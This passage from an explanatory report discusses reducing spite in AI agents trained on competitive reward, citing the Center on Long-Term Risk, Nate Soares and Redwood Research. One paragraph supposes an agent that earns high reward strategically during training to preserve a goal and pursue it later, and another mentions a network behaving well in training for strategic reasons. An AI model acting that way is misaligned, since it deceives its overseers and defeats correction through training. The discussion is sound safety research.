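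None of these experiments measured both the skill gained from opposed reward and any increase in spite, so a developer cannot yet weigh one against the other. A sensible first step is to try a version of the task that uses individual or shared reward and still gives the agent an improving partner. If the agent learns nearly as much from that version as from opposed reward, there is little reason to risk making it more spiteful. If it learns much more from opposed reward, the developer can use opposed reward and test the agent for spite afterwards.

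### Whether reducing spite helps if alignment fails

The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that reducing spite should help even if developers fail to give an AI system the right goals. A system that does not value others' losses should be less likely to choose a destructive fight over a settlement or to cause suffering for its own sake. The benefit might also last, because agents generally try to preserve their own preferences.

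If alignment fails, developers could not control the system's goals. The argument works only if they could, even so, influence this one part of those goals. The Center considers two accounts of how training forms goals.

In the first case, early training has a lasting effect. An agent picks up rough motives, such as harming whoever gets in its way, and some of these later settle into a stable goal. Once the agent understands how training works, it earns high reward so that it can eventually pursue that goal in the outside world, and later training no longer changes the goal. Developers then have to reduce spite early, and they must be able to predict which motives a given kind of training produces and whether those motives will lead to a more or less spiteful final goal.

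In the second account, the order of training hardly matters. The agent's final goal depends on what the reward favours overall and on which kinds of solution a neural network learns most easily, so using less winner-takes-all selection at any stage could reduce spite. But this works only if the agent learns roughly the goal that the reward measures and applies it as intended in new situations. A network might instead tend to learn some unrelated goal and behave well in training for strategic reasons. Changing the reward would then have little effect on that goal and reveal little about it.

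Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, has objected to similar proposals. He argues that even if developers can shape an agent's early motives, it could be impossible to foresee how those motives will combine into a coherent goal. The Center replies that the debate is too undeveloped to support strong conclusions either way. It would give up on this approach if, for example, researchers found that agents with clearly spiteful early motives never ended up with spiteful goals.

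That finding would be good news, since it would remove one of the main reasons to fear spite. Real unpredictability would be worse, because a spiteful goal could then emerge from harmless motives as well as spiteful ones. Early intervention would be less useful in that case, but there would still be no reason to think that removing spite early makes a spiteful goal more likely.

Evidence on whether early motives last is mixed. Redwood Research proposes giving models a relatively harmless desire for high scores in case a worse motive would otherwise develop. It cites signs that motives instilled in the first stage of training can survive later stages, but also results suggesting that motives instilled somewhat later may not carry over to new environments. Brennan and colleagues' small networks retained what they had learned about conduct for much longer if they kept training on old examples.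 The Center has moved from measuring tendencies such as spite to studying how they arise and how to steer them, according to its *Model Persona Research Agenda*. Its *Summer Update 2026* announced a narrower focus on malevolent personas, the hostile characters that a language model can adopt.

With so much unsettled, the drawbacks of each precaution matter. Selecting agents on absolute reward, taking baselines from separate games, splitting tournament pools and filtering pointless revenge out of human demonstrations have fairly small drawbacks. They also reduce needless conflict among agents whose goals are otherwise fine, so a developer can justify them without any theory of how final goals form. Other measures have larger drawbacks. The Center suggests removing games in which one player's boldness discourages the other's, but these include ordinary markets, and an agent that will trade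 in markets needs to practise in them. The case for giving up that practice depends much more on being able to predict what a misaligned system would want.
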